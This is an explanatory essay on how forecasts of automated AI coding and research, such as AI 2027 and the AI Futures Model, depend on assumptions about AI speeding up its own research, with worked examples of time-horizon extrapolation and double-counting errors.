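# How much short AI timelines depend on the assumed speedup of AI research

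## What is an AI research speedup, and how does it change a forecast date?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach some stated level of ability. Several of the most discussed timelines forecast when AI could write all the software at a leading AI company, or run the company's research without human staff. Forecasters start from measured trends, such as the growth of the computing power ("compute") used in training, and add assumptions about what might change those trends. A common assumption is that AI systems will help their developers more as they improve, so that each generation brings the next one sooner. This cycle is called the research feedback loop.

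AI 2027, a scenario that a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relies on such a loop. In the version where companies keep racing, a company has AI that outdoes its best programmers in March 2027 and the best humans at every cognitive task by December (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025, *Takeoff Forecast*). How much later these dates would fall without the loop depends on what AI speeds up, by how much, and how early it starts to help.

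### Milestone, distance and pace

A timeline model needs a milestone, a distance to it, and a pace at which AI progress covers the distance.

The milestone in AI 2027's timeline model is the superhuman coder (SC). *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as an AI system that a company could use to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, on 5% of its compute budget, with each copy doing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. An SC need not be able to decide which experiments are worth running. The AI Futures Model, which the same group released at the end of 2025, has a less demanding milestone, the automated coder (AC). In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project describes an AC as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AC and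 SC dates are therefore not interchangeable, and a model that gives both will usually put AC first.

Forecasters most often measure this distance in terms of the time horizon, a metric introduced by METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its 50% horizon, the length it completes half the time, is longer. In early 2025, the longest 80% horizon available to Lifland and Jurkovic was 15 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

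The two forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon an SC would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of working time, about 10 doublings from 15 minutes, while Lifland's was ten years, about 16 doublings. Both gave a median estimate of 4.5 months per doubling. At that constant pace, Jurkovic's horizon would take about 45 months to reach and Lifland's about 73, so their disagreement about the horizon alone would put them more than two years apart. These figures don't allow for research automation, the cost and speed an SC requires, or a superexponential trend, in which doublings get easier and each takes less time than the one before.

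Another unit of distance is effective compute, which combines the size of training runs with the quality of the algorithms. For a survey of forecasters, METR (2025) defined the increase in effective compute between an older and a newer model as the factor by which developers would have had to scale up the older model's compute to match the newer model, using the algorithms available at the time of the older model. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

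AI 2027's more complex method measures the distance to an SC in months of work. Lifland and Jurkovic list the gaps between an AI that does well on a research benchmark and an SC, such as coping with very large codebases or working without ready-made tests. They estimate how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress, then add up the months. Their simulation works through this total faster as less work remains.

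Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) gives a simple model of why AI research would speed up. If AI can do a fraction *f* of AI research tasks, human researchers concentrate on the rest, and the labour available for each remaining task grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). That factor is 1.33 if AI can do a quarter of the tasks and 2 if it can do half, which Kwa takes as the plausible range for January 2026. More labour improves the software faster, better software adds to effective compute, and higher effective compute raises *f* again. At 99% automation the factor is 100, but progress is less than 100 times as fast, because extra labour brings diminishing returns and experiments still need compute.

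### Four quantities that share a name

People use "the speedup" for at least four different things, and the differences between them are large enough to move a forecast by years.

Coding uplift is the speedup of software engineering alone. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that it is about 2x now and expects it to be about 20x when an AC arrives. The group's full model gives 32x at AC in the median case.

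Research labour uplift covers everything researchers do, including reading, thinking, and designing and interpreting experiments. AI currently helps most with code, so this uplift should be lower than coding uplift. The same update cites a private estimate of 1.7x for research labour uplift by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and adds that coding uplift would presumably be higher.

The AI R&D progress multiplier measures how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, rather than how much research effort it adds. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing two versions of a company, one that uses AI to improve its algorithms and one that is not allowed to. Neither can scale up its compute much. If the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5.

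The last kind of speedup is in overall AI progress, which includes the contribution of growing compute. METR asked about this kind in its survey, and defined "3X acceleration" as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

A gain shrinks as it passes down this list. In an illustration from AI 2027, Lifland and Jurkovic imagine AI agents that make many researchers 50% more productive. They suggest that, after compute bottlenecks, this might make algorithmic progress only 15% faster. They also assume that algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024 and compute for the other half. If the compute half is unchanged, overall progress speeds up by about 7.5%. The same AI can therefore be reported as a "50% speedup" or a "7.5% speedup", depending on which quantity is meant.

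The even split between software and compute is an assumption. Forethought, a research group that has simulated what happens after AI automates AI research, also assumes that half of recent progress came from software. It defines software as everything apart from additional compute: algorithms, data, fine-tuning, and the tools and techniques that get more out of a finished model. Lifland changed his own starting figure to 55% in May 2025.

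The dilution is just as strong at the far end of the scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an SC would make the coding part of research about 100 times as fast, yet their estimate of its progress multiplier is only 5. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and choose what to try next. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and supplies half of progress, a multiplier of 5 makes overall progress about 3 times as fast. (What halves is the gain above 1, and not the multiplier itself. For very large multipliers the two come to nearly the same thing.)

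Kwa (2026) makes a similar calculation with more recent numbers. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest standard economic model implies that the researcher's total output is multiplied by 8 to the power of one half, or 2.83x. Greenblatt has suggested that research progress grows with labour to the power of roughly 0.55, which would turn the 2.83x increase in output into a 1.77x speedup in research progress. Kwa acknowledges that eight times as many lines may not be eight times as much useful code. But even if one accepts the eightfold figure, using it as the progress multiplier in a timeline model would overstate the speedup more than fourfold.

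### Removing, freezing and reducing the speedup

One can test how much a forecast depends on the feedback loop by changing the loop and rerunning the model. There are three natural changes. Removing the speedup means that AI gives researchers no help. Freezing it means that AI keeps helping as much as it does today. Reducing it means that the help still grows, but by less than in the original model.

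Removing the speedup and freezing it are equivalent only if AI contributes nothing to research today. If AI does contribute, the current pace of progress already includes some of its help. A forecast that freezes the speedup continues at that pace, while a forecast that removes it has to start from a slower one. A modeller who means to remove the speedup can easily freeze it by mistake, by setting the multiplier to 1 but leaving the measured trend unchanged.

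Frozen and removed runs are also odd as forecasts, because in both, AI gets steadily closer to doing all of a company's coding while the company's coders get no more out of it than they do now. It seems better to read them as a measure of how much a model's date depends on the loop. A reduced run describes a future that could happen, but its date depends heavily on which part of the rise one cuts, since help in the early years has longer to add up than help just before the milestone.

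### Three kinds of median

Published dates are also hard to compare because "median" can mean different things. It can be the date from a single model run with every input set to its median value, the middle date among thousands of simulations with randomly drawn inputs, or the middle of the forecaster's overall view after accounting for the model's flaws and omissions.

Lifland's numbers for AI 2027 show how far these can diverge, even for the same milestone. He gave a 45% chance that the time horizon trend was superexponential, 45% that it was exponential, and 10% that it was slowing. A single run uses only one of these shapes. With the time-horizon model's other inputs at their medians, the superexponential version gives an SC in January 2027 and the exponential version gives September 2028. The median of his simulations, which mix all three shapes, was August 2027. His all-things-considered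 median was 2030, because he also weighed the gap-counting method, which gave December 2028, and factors outside both models, such as geopolitics and the wider economy.

The most likely single year, or mode, adds to the confusion. These distributions have long tails that stretch past 2050, so the mode falls well before the median. In the first version of Lifland's time-horizon model, the mode was 2026. When several newspapers reported in early 2026 that the authors had pushed back their dates, some compared an old mode with a new median, and some mistook a model run with Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's opinion. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* responds to those articles.

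Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. The group admits that it had not been clear about this before.

### What a doubled pace is worth

Suppose a milestone is 60 months of work away at today's overall pace of progress. If the pace doubled immediately, reaching the milestone would take 30 months. With the feedback loop, the pace starts at today's level and rises gradually. If it increases linearly with the work completed and doubles only at the milestone, getting there takes 60 × ln 2, or about 42 months. The gradual doubling therefore saves about 18 months, compared with 30 for the immediate one. If software is half of progress, doubling the overall pace requires a progress multiplier of 3.

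The table also includes some variations. The removed run assumes that AI's current help makes overall progress 10% faster.

| Run | Pace of overall progress | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup removed | About 9% below today's throughout | 66 |
| Speedup frozen | Today's throughout | 60 |
| Speedup arrives late | Today's for the first 40 months of work, then rises to 2x | 54 |
| Speedup reduced | Rises steadily to 1.5x | 49 |
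| Speedup kept | Rises steadily to 2x | 42 |

The late speedup reaches the same doubled pace as the kept one but saves only 6 months instead of 18. It also saves less than a speedup that starts immediately and never exceeds 1.5x. A more powerful AI at the end would not help much either, because only 20 months of work remain after 40 months. Even infinitely fast research from then on could bring the date forward by at most 20 months.

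## What dates do forecasts give without a research feedback loop?

A forecaster can reach an early date without assuming that AI will give growing help with research, by extending a measured trend at the same pace until it crosses a threshold. The best-known forecasts of this kind give dates from 2027 to 2050. Some of that spread arises because the forecasts are for different milestones.

### Compute and the human brain

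The oldest baselines compare computers with brains. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second a brain performs, and in 1988 he predicted human-level AI for 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train a brain, whereas earlier forecasts had used the compute needed to run one. She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Each anchor is a guess, based on biology, at the training compute required. One of the lowest is the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, and the highest is the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution.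 These are many orders of magnitude apart, so Cotra weighted the anchors to get a probability distribution.

She then projected when developers could afford that much compute, given growing budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms. If the requirement is a million times the effective compute of the largest training run so far, developers would reach it in 30 years if these three factors together raised effective compute tenfold every five years, or in 12 years if they raised it tenfold every two years.

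Cotra's median was 2050. She estimated the rate of algorithmic progress separately and used it as an input, so in her model an AI system trained in 2035 does nothing to improve the algorithms of 2036. Davidson's compute-centric model and Epoch's GATE later kept the idea of a compute requirement and added this feedback. Later forecasts in this tradition can also give earlier dates for other reasons. The AI Futures Project has pointed out that compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson's model had assumed, and faster progress in these inputs would bring the forecast date forward even in a model without a feedback loop.

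### Time horizons in calendar time

A newer baseline extrapolates what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They concluded that if the trend held and carried over to real software work, within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* makes a looser claim, that AI agents may match human researchers at months-long projects "in under a decade" if recent trends hold.

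The forecaster plots horizons against release dates and extends the line, leaving out compute, staff and algorithms. This assumes that whatever combination of them lengthened horizons in the past will keep doing so at the same rate. Forecaster Peter Wildeford's horizon model is more flexible and lets doublings get easier or harder, but it also leaves out research automation and any change in the growth of compute or staff.

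METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how each point on the plot is calculated. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from the human time, and reads both the 50% and 80% horizons off that curve. Lifland and Jurkovic note that in METR's original data, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

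The estimated doubling time for 50% horizons depends on which years the fit includes. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks and got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024.

The doubling time also depends on the tasks. The old task set gave 109 days for the period since 2024. With the new set, METR's time horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for selecting them, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from its choice of tasks. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after publishing these figures.

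### From a doubling time to a date

To turn a doubling time into a date, one needs only a starting horizon and a required one:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

The table below starts on 1 April 2026 with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had that spring. The required horizons are the two AI 2027 forecasters' estimates for a superhuman coder (SC). Jurkovic's estimate is a month and a half of work, and Lifland's is ten years. They count 2,000 hours to a working year, so Jurkovic's horizon is 250 hours, or 6.3 doublings from the starting point, and Lifland's is 20,000 hours, or 12.7 doublings.

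| Doubling time | Trend it describes | 250 hours | 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 50% horizons since 2024 | October 2027 | May 2029 |
| 4.2 months | 80% horizons | June 2028 | September 2030 |
| 196 days | 50% horizons since 2019 | August 2029 | January 2033 |

The UK AI Security Institute estimated the middle figure from METR's data in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). It is the only one of the three figures that, like the starting point, is for 80% reliability. The other two rows assume that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons. METR calls the two trends very similar, though Lifland and Jurkovic estimate doubling times of 7.5 months at 80% and 7 months at 50% from the 2019–2025 data. A difference of that size would make the last date in the table about six months later.

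An SC must also be fast and cheap, so the date for the required horizon isn't quite the date for an SC either. Lifland and Jurkovic added a median of 4 months for speed and cost, then subtracted 1.2 months because companies have better models internally than the ones they release. Together, these adjustments would make every date in the table about three months later.

A larger problem is that nobody can yet measure the horizons in the last two columns. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and 250 hours is more than 15 times that. The starting value is below 16 hours, but it comes from the same kind of fitted curve as the 50% horizon, and there is little data for long tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 set that should take a person at least eight hours, and used estimates for the rest.

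Errors in the starting horizon have a fairly small effect on the forecast dates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is only 1.2 doublings, which shifts the forecast dates by three and a half to eight months, depending on the row. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test and that could change the doubling time itself.

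The required horizon is far more uncertain. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years, with a median of ten years. That median refers to an extrapolation of METR's own tasks, timed in METR's way. For real work, timed on the best people with strong incentives, his median was six months. METR's testers usually lack background knowledge of a task, and METR says its horizons are closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in the time than to what an experienced employee could. An AI would therefore need a longer horizon on METR's scale to match a company's own engineers.

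Because the formula takes a logarithm, Lifland's very wide interval gives a limited range of dates. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, the one-month requirement gives April 2028 and the 1,200-year requirement gives early 2033, a difference of nearly five years without any change to the trend.

### Revenue

Another baseline extrapolates AI revenue instead of benchmarks. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project used data from the research group Epoch to estimate when the leading AI companies' annual revenue would reach $100 trillion, which would be most of the world economy. Their revenue was about $20 billion a year, growing by a factor of about 4.1 annually. At that rate, the required 5,000-fold increase takes about six years, so the date is around the end of 2031.

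The threshold is arbitrary, and a threshold of $10 trillion would put the date in spring 2030. The growth rate is just as uncertain. At 3x a year, revenue wouldn't reach the original threshold until autumn 2033. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that every earlier fast-growing technology sector has eventually levelled off, but gave the method some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work. Revenue can also grow for reasons that have little to do with better AI, such as a company moving chips from research to serving customers.

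In its August 2026 update, the group tied revenue to AI capability instead of calendar dates, so slower data centre construction delays revenue and faster AI research brings it forward. The forecast is more realistic as a result, but it is no longer a baseline without a research feedback loop.

### Coding uplift

The same update contains a simple model with three inputs: how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies today (the coding uplift), how quickly that uplift is growing, and how large it would have to be at the automated coder (AC) milestone. The model assumes that coding uplift minus one grows exponentially.

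One is subtracted because an uplift of 1x means no help. If uplift goes from 1.1x to 1.2x, coding is only 9% faster than before, but AI's contribution has doubled. The time to an AC is therefore

months = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2x now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x at AC. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

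This baseline is about AI's help with research, but it is feedback-free because the growing uplift doesn't affect the doubling time. Coders become 20 times as fast by the end, yet the models they are building don't improve any sooner. The group's full model adds this feedback, together with changes in compute and staffing. In the full model, the doubling time can also shorten near AC, as the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve.

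The next table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time. The alternatives all come from the August update, and the quality of the evidence for them varies widely.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | AC date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32x needed, as in the full model's median case | 4.95 | 25 | August 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from surveys of Anthropic staff | 4.25 | 15 | October 2027 |
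| Uplift of 4x now, the average in Anthropic's April survey | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.04x now, close to Kokotajlo's lower bound | 8.89 | 44 | April 2030 |

The uncertainty in this method is mainly in the starting uplift, whereas in the horizon method the starting point was fairly secure and the required level varied by a factor of 80. Raising the required uplift from 20x to 32x delays the forecast by less than four months, which is a large part of why the AI Futures Project now gives this method the most weight. Lowering the starting uplift from 2x to 1.04x delays it by almost two years, because the method extrapolates the uplift minus one, which shrinks by a factor of 25.

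Kokotajlo's result is close to the AC median he gave in the spring, which had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He was struck that extrapolating uplift, revenue and time horizons, each within the full model, also gave him nearly the same AC date. He chose the inputs to all three, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but says it may still have been biased towards its existing views.

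### Why the trends may slow down

All of these baselines assume that the causes of the past trend will continue. Compute growth in particular may slow, because chip production, investment and energy all limit it. In their gap-counting method, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that compute growth would halve from 2029 if no SC had arrived, and that the part of progress due to human researchers would halve from about 2028 as hiring slowed.

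If the pace of the horizon trend halves from the start of 2029, the earliest dates in the horizon table don't change, because AI would already have reached the required horizon by then. September 2030 becomes May 2032, and January 2033 becomes January 2037. A slowdown in inputs therefore delays the later forecasts most, which widens the gap between short and long timelines.

The fastest trend may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January 2026 figures, puts recent growth at about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and its developers' software rewards success. Companies began to scale this up quickly around 2024, when it used only a small part of their training compute. Once it uses a large part, it can't grow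 much faster than training compute as a whole. Kokotajlo leaned towards the same explanation in December 2025. If the doubling time were 89 days until the end of 2026 and 196 days after that, AI would reach 250 hours in September 2028 instead of October 2027, and 20,000 hours in February 2032 instead of May 2029.

The steepest line is also suspect for a statistical reason. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so a line fitted from either year probably includes some unusually easy doublings. Outside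 that stretch the relationship is close to a straight line, which is more encouraging for extrapolation from three hours upwards.

The hardest objection to answer is that METR's tasks differ from the work an SC or AC would have to do. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can score them. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR-based forecasts imply. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short time over which to judge a trend, but if the gap is real and growing, the doubling times in the horizon table are too short for forecasting SC or AC, and requiring a longer horizon only partly corrects for this.

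To try to close some of this gap, METR tested public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The new work includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Fully automating research would require the kind of judgment needed to design evaluations, though an AC, which only has to write code, might not need it.

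### Why the trends may speed up

The baselines could also be too late. If longer horizons become progressively easier to reach, a constant doubling time overstates the wait even without research feedback. METR's human times may also understate AI horizons because they average only successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises AI horizons by 28–47%. At 4.2 months per doubling, that would bring the dates forward by about two months.

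The dates would change much more if AI progress is already faster than the old trend. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3x to 3x. If time horizons had grown twice as fast from April 2026, the 250-hour date in the 4.2-month row would be May 2027, 13 months earlier than in the table. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own work on research, so a baseline that starts from the new pace would still include that speedup, held constant.

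In the middle row of the horizon table, reaching 20,000 hours takes 53 months. A feedback loop that steadily raised the overall pace to 2x by the milestone would save about 16 months. Without a loop, using the 89-day doubling time also saves about 16 months, while using the 196-day doubling time adds 28. Replacing Lifland's required horizon with Jurkovic's saves 27 months.

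## Do past trends already include AI's help with research?

A forecaster who extends a measured trend and then speeds it up to account for AI's help can easily count some of that help twice. The AI R&D progress multiplier is measured relative to a company that uses no AI, but the trends come from companies that were already using it. Their pace therefore already includes some of the speedup that the full multiplier would add.

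Time horizons have grown faster since 2024. A forecaster can take this as a sign that AI is speeding up research or that longer horizons are inherently easier to reach, but using the same data to justify including both effects in a model counts the evidence twice.

### Counting today's help twice

Suppose AI makes software progress 1.3 times as fast today as it would be without AI, and will one day make it 2.6 times as fast. Compared with today, software progress will have doubled, so the trend needs a factor of 2 and not 2.6. In general, the right factor is future help divided by present help:

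pace relative to today = (1 − s) + s × (future multiplier ÷ present multiplier)

Here *s* is software's share of today's progress, and compute supplies the rest at an unchanged rate.

If a milestone is ten doublings away and the observed doubling time is 4 months, reaching it takes 40 months as long as AI's help stays constant. A forecaster who knows that AI already speeds up software progress 1.3x might apply that figure to the trend, but this counts the speedup twice, because the observed doubling time already includes it. If software is half of progress, the mistake raises the overall pace to 1.15 times the observed one and shortens the forecast to about 35 months. With a present speedup of 2x, the same mistake gives about 27 months.

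The next table adds a case in which AI's help rises steadily with the work completed and reaches 5x at the milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess 5x for a superhuman coder (SC). All figures in the table are in months.

| AI's present help with software | Help stays constant | Constant, but counted twice | Help rises to 5x | Rises to 5x, but counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05x | 40 | 39 | 23 | 22 |
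| 1.3x | 40 | 35 | 25 | 21 |
| 2x | 40 | 27 | 30 | 18 |

When AI contributes almost nothing today, the mistake hardly matters. At 2x it takes a year off the forecast. It also reverses the effect of learning that AI helps more than one had thought. If AI already doubles the pace of software progress, then reaching 5x would only multiply today's help by 2.5, so there is less acceleration still to come and the correct date moves later. The forecaster who double counts moves it earlier. (In practice, the same news might also be a reason to expect more than 5x at the end, or to think the milestone is closer, so it needn't delay the forecast overall.)

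"Present help" means the help AI gave researchers during the period the trend covers. A trend fitted to 2024 data already includes that year's help. If AI helps more in 2026, the forecast should add only the increase. The software share must also be measured over the same period as the trend, because AI's help raises it. If software and compute contributed equally before AI began to help, a 1.3x speedup raises software's share to 57%.

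AI 2027's timeline model made a small mistake of this kind. Lifland and Jurkovic measured the distance to an SC in months of work at the 2024 pace, then started their simulation with a median multiplier of about 1.1x on that pace. The AI Futures Project acknowledged the mistake in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which gives the group's views as of December 2025. Combined estimates from six people connected with the group put the multiplier at roughly 1.03x to 1.08x during 2024, so the real increase over the 2024 pace was between 1.02x and 1.07x.

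This had little effect on the median date. In the time-horizon version of the model, the median distance to SC was about 60 months of work at the 2024 pace, and Lifland's median multiplier at SC was 8.5x. With these values, dividing the multiplier throughout by the speedup AI already provided in 2024 makes the SC arrive a little more than a month later. The error was larger in some simulations, because the model drew the present multiplier from a distribution with an 80% interval of 1.03x to 1.3x. A simulation that drew 1.3x started 15% faster than the trend it was supposed to extend.

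### One bend, two explanations

The speed at which time horizons grow is the product of two things:

doublings per month = doublings per tenfold increase in effective compute × tenfold increases per month

AI's help with research raises the second term, the growth rate of effective compute, because better software adds to effective compute. An inherently superexponential trend, in the sense AI 2027 uses, raises the first term, the number of horizon doublings per increase in effective compute, because each further doubling needs a smaller increase as horizons get longer. METR's plot shows only the product of the two terms, which is the rate at which horizons double. In the data available in 2025, the doubling time had been about 7 months for most of the period and perhaps 4 months since 2024, so the product had risen by a factor of about 1.75. If one explanation accounts for all of that rise,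 the data provide no support for the other.

Peter Johnson, one of two critics the AI Futures Project paid $500 for finding faults in the model, raised this objection in an online exchange with Lifland. He said either effect would be easier to defend alone, but he couldn't see how to defend both without counting the evidence twice.

Lifland replied that these were clearly separate dynamics. AI could speed up research on the way to an SC, and the horizon trend might also be superexponential even before accounting for that speedup. He added that there was already some empirical evidence for a superexponential trend.

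Johnson said that, according to Epoch's data, research had contributed a constant absolute amount to AI progress and a shrinking share of the total, yet AI 2027 assumed that research progress was accelerating. He argued that this assumption alone would explain METR's steeper slope, so using the slope to justify an extra superexponential term was double counting.

Lifland is right that both effects could be real, and a model isn't wrong just because it includes both. But Johnson was asking what evidence there was for each. The empirical evidence Lifland had in mind was probably the steeper slope. If so, he could use it only after subtracting the part due to AI's help.

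If software is half of progress, AI would have to speed up software progress 2.5x to raise the overall pace by a factor of 1.75. The group's highest estimate of that speedup for 2024 was 1.08x, which would raise the overall pace by 4%. On those numbers, AI's help explains almost none of the steepening, and Johnson's argument fails at its second step.

But the published code implied far more help than this. It raised the multiplier by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, from about 1.1x at the start to 8.5x at SC. Extended backwards from the start, that rule takes the multiplier below 1 in less than three months. At 24 months' worth of progress before the start, the multiplier is about 0.5, which would mean that AI was halving the speed of software research. The rise from 0.5 to 1.1 would by itself have made overall progress about 40% faster, which is a good part of the steepening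 that METR observed.

Lifland had meant to apply the rule to the multiplier minus one, which ensures that AI never slows research down. The mistake affects how well each version of the model reproduces past time horizons. With the faulty rule, an exponential trend fitted the past fairly well and a superexponential one fitted badly, because the erroneous change in AI's help had already bent the curve and the superexponential term bent it again. With the intended rule, the superexponential version fits much better and the exponential version misses the earliest systems. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* attributes the good fit largely to luck, since nobody had tested it before publication. Johnson's criticism is fair for the code that AI 2027 used, but weaker for the model Lifland had intended.

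By December 2025 the group had stopped relying on the recent speedup. It agreed with titotal that the speedup was not strong evidence for a superexponential trend, and said it relied more on conceptual arguments. One is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must at some point become steeper than exponential.

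This argument doesn't use the 2024 data, so it doesn't count them twice. It also doesn't establish that the bend has begun. Lifland's intuition was that doublings would become substantially easier once horizons reached somewhere between weeks and months, but the best AI systems had 80% horizons of minutes when he published the model. Yet in the superexponential version of AI 2027's model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, right from the start. Lifland still came to think he should have given superexponential growth more than the 45% weight he had assigned it.

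The steepening may also have a cause that involves neither effect. If it came from companies' rapid scale-up of reinforcement learning, as Kokotajlo and others have suggested, the trend got a temporary boost. A forecaster who treats that boost as the start of a superexponential trend assumes it will continue indefinitely, and adding a research speedup makes the forecast earlier still. Lifland seems to have allowed for some of this, since his median doubling time rose from 4.5 months in the original model to between 5.5 and 6 months by December 2025.

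Ordinary growth in compute could also explain much of the trend. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests that the steady growth of time horizons since 2019 came from exponential growth in compute over the same years. If so, AI's help with research contributed little to the trend and there is little risk of counting it twice, but the trend would slow if compute growth did.

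In the earlier example, ten doublings take 40 months if each takes 4 months. They take 26 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and 25 months if doublings don't get any easier but the research speedup from AI rises from 1.3x to 5x. With both effects, they take 16 months. That forecast is right if both effects exist, but about nine months too early if both were inferred from the same acceleration in the data.

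A modeller can avoid the problem by using one term for everything that bends the curve. AI 2027 did roughly this in the capability graph on its website. Its authors intended each doubling to be 15% shorter than the one before, with no separate research speedup, and they describe the larger percentage as a crude way to account for research automation. In the example, this gives 21 months. But nobody can remove the speedup from such a curve to see how much the date depends on it.

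### Starting from human-only progress

The AI Futures Model, which replaced AI 2027's timeline model, handles the two effects separately. The version that uses time horizons works as follows.

1. Simulate a "human-only" history, in which AI gives researchers no help, to estimate how effective compute grew over time.
2. Match this growth to the measured horizons of AI systems by release date. This turns a trend in time into a relationship between effective compute and time horizon.
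3. Extend the relationship to the horizon that an automated coder (AC) would need, and read off the effective compute required.
4. Run the model forward with AI's help switched on, and see when effective compute reaches that level.

A superexponential trend lowers the effective compute required in the third step. AI's help comes in at the fourth step and affects only how soon the world reaches that level. If AI had given no help in the past, this procedure would count each effect once.

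But AI has helped, and by 2026 the difference was no longer negligible. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that the model had treated today's rate of progress as equal to the human-only rate, because the human-only history is easier to simulate. Effective compute had actually been growing faster than that, so the model underestimated how much of it each doubling of the horizon had taken. This made the effective compute required for the AC too low, and with AI's help switched on, the simulated company reached it too early.

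This is the same mistake as applying a full multiplier to a trend that already includes some of AI's help, but it is harder to spot because no step in the calculation multiplies anything twice. The human-only simulation was meant to prevent it, but that works only if the simulation runs slower than real history by exactly the amount AI has contributed. The modeller therefore still needs a good estimate of how much AI already helps.

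The group mentioned the correction under "various minor code changes" and did not say how far it moved the dates. Readers can't work out the effect from the new forecasts, which were slightly earlier overall, because the group had also added two new ways of estimating the AC's requirement and changed other parts of the model.

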